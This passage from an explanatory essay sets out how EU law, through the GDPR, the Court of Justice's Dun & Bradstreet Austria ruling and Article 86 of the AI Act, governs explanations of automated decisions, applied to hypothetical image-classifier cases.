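| Developer | Find flaws and repair them | Weights, activations, training pictures, and circuits where anyone has traced them |
| Auditor | Check the developer's claims | The ability to run the model on altered pictures, and error rates for different groups |
| Regulator | Compare the system with the law | Records, legal power to demand access, and staff or outside experts who can use it |

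Giving everyone the most detailed explanation would not solve the problem. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a customer, and some of it can do harm. Martens and colleagues describe a card company that tells people why it flagged a payment, such as that the amount was exactly $500. Fraudsters who learn this will steal $499 next time. Explanations can also reveal private facts about people in the training data. They cost money too. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a company explains 100 million ordinary payments a day, though nobody asked it to, and at a cent each this costs a million dollars a day.

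People who take aspirin today rely on experts who understand how it works, but people who use an image classifier rely on developers who understand it only in part. These developers have traced parts of some networks but have never fully retraced the path from a photograph to its label. They can offer test results, known flaws and partial accounts of the mechanism, and they should not let the public believe that they have more.

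The public cannot judge the experts' work directly, so it needs other reasons to trust them. An auditor whose income depends on pleasing the developer gives the public little reason for trust. The public has stronger reasons if the auditor is independent, can run the model without the developer's permission, and publishes what goes wrong, and if developers are penalized for lying to the auditor. It also helps if an ordinary person's complaint can start an investigation, because people harmed by a flaw often notice it before the experts do.

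European law has some of these elements. A regulation published in July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, amends the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. It lets the AI Office, a supervisory body in the European Commission, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can appoint independent experts and auditors and fine companies that mislead it. A complaint can prompt it to use its powers. But the Office supervises only certain systems, such as those built into very large online platforms and some from the makers of general-purpose models, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

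National authorities oversee most other systems, and some countries have been slow to appoint theirs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer of 2026, lists only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact points and three more that were waiting for a final national decision. The public has less reason to rely on these authorities until they exist and have expert staff.

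### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In a case from Vienna, a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given CK this information, and a dispute followed about what it had to disclose.

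In his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, reports that the little information the company had disclosed gave CK a particularly high credit rating. Yet the company had actually rated her as unable to afford even €10 a month. CK could see that something was wrong only because the explanation so clearly contradicted the decision. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder for her to detect.

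The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK could understand her profile only if she received the mathematical formula and an explanation of every value in it. The expert thought she would also need details of at least 25 comparable cases to check that this information was accurate. The company objected that its algorithm was a trade secret, and details of the 25 cases would have exposed other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

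The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment in case C-203/22 in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her only an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

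If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did.

This is close to the argument for limited public understanding, but with the safeguard that an official can examine the material behind the account CK gets, which must be one she can use. The Court held that the formula alone would not explain the decision, but it didn't rule out her ever seeing it. It wrote that telling people what would have changed the result could be appropriate, but it didn't require companies to do so. Companies must describe what they "actually applied", which rules out Lee's machine for writing convincing stories if somebody checks.

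### Article 86 and its date

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation uses the output of a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision about someone. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

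| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Taken solely by automated means | Taken by an organisation using the system's output, even if a person decides |
| Areas of life | Any, if the decision uses personal data | Those in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What the person learns | Which data the organisation used, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

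The GDPR covers slightly more than the table suggests. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where the GDPR or another EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

On the natural reading, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act as a whole became applicable, despite news reports of a delay. The July 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and White & Case note that the delay is limited to Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 still holds for provisions without a date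 of their own.

Someone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 may still face legal obstacles. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that no system legally has that status yet. A bigger obstacle is the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this also exempts organisations that use today's systems from Article 86 until such a redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a claim.

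BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86. It proposes that people should first get an explanation and then be able to use it in a complaint to the authorities. It argues that the explanation therefore has to help them recognise violations, such as biased data or a lack of human supervision. This would make the right to an explanation much more useful, but it goes well beyond what the article's phrase "main elements of the decision" clearly requires.

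### What this would mean for a picture

Neither law requires an explanation when a phone files a holiday photograph under "cat", because nothing significant follows from the label. Suppose instead that a landlord who forbids pets points a camera at the hallway. A classifier scores each picture, and any score above 0.90 for "cat" automatically ends the lease of the tenant in it. One tenant loses her flat because a picture of her carrying a fur hat scored 0.94.

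Annex III does not list private tenancies, so Article 86 would not help her, but the GDPR would. Under the Court's ruling, the landlord would have to tell her which picture the system used, that it compared the score with a limit of 0.90, and that nothing else counted. A log of the network's multiplications would not be enough, and a heat map alone probably would not be either, since it would show a bright patch on the hat but not how the system turned the picture into a decision.

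The Court's suggestion about different data is harder to apply to pictures than to credit records. "If your income were €200 higher" is easy to understand, but the smallest change to a photograph that flips its label is usually invisible noise. The landlord would have to change something people can recognise, such as replacing the hat with a plain bag, and run the classifier again. If the score drops to 0.08, the hat was decisive, and the tenant can bring the hat to the hearing. If the score stays at 0.93, the classifier was responding to something else, perhaps the cat on a neighbour's doormat. The landlord might try ten edits and report only the one that suits him, so an authority should be able to run its own tests.

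Article 86 could matter to a student whose university uses software to detect cheating in online exams, a use that Annex III covers. Suppose the software flags 40 seconds of a two-hour video, and an examiner watches only those seconds and fails the student. The university would have to tell her that the software chose what the examiner saw, and explain which elements led to the decision, such as an object in her hand. It might not have to explain why the network flagged those seconds. If the student suspects the software flags people with a facial tic more often than others, an explanation of her case can't show whether she is right. An auditor would have to compare the error rates for many students.

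Article 86 mostly doesn't cover AI that reads medical scans. It refers only to Annex III of the Act, and White & Case place AI in medical devices under Annex I, for which the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028. A patient whose doctor relied on a tumour classifier would therefore usually have to seek an explanation under medical law, even though researchers have studied explanations for scans more than for any other kind of picture.
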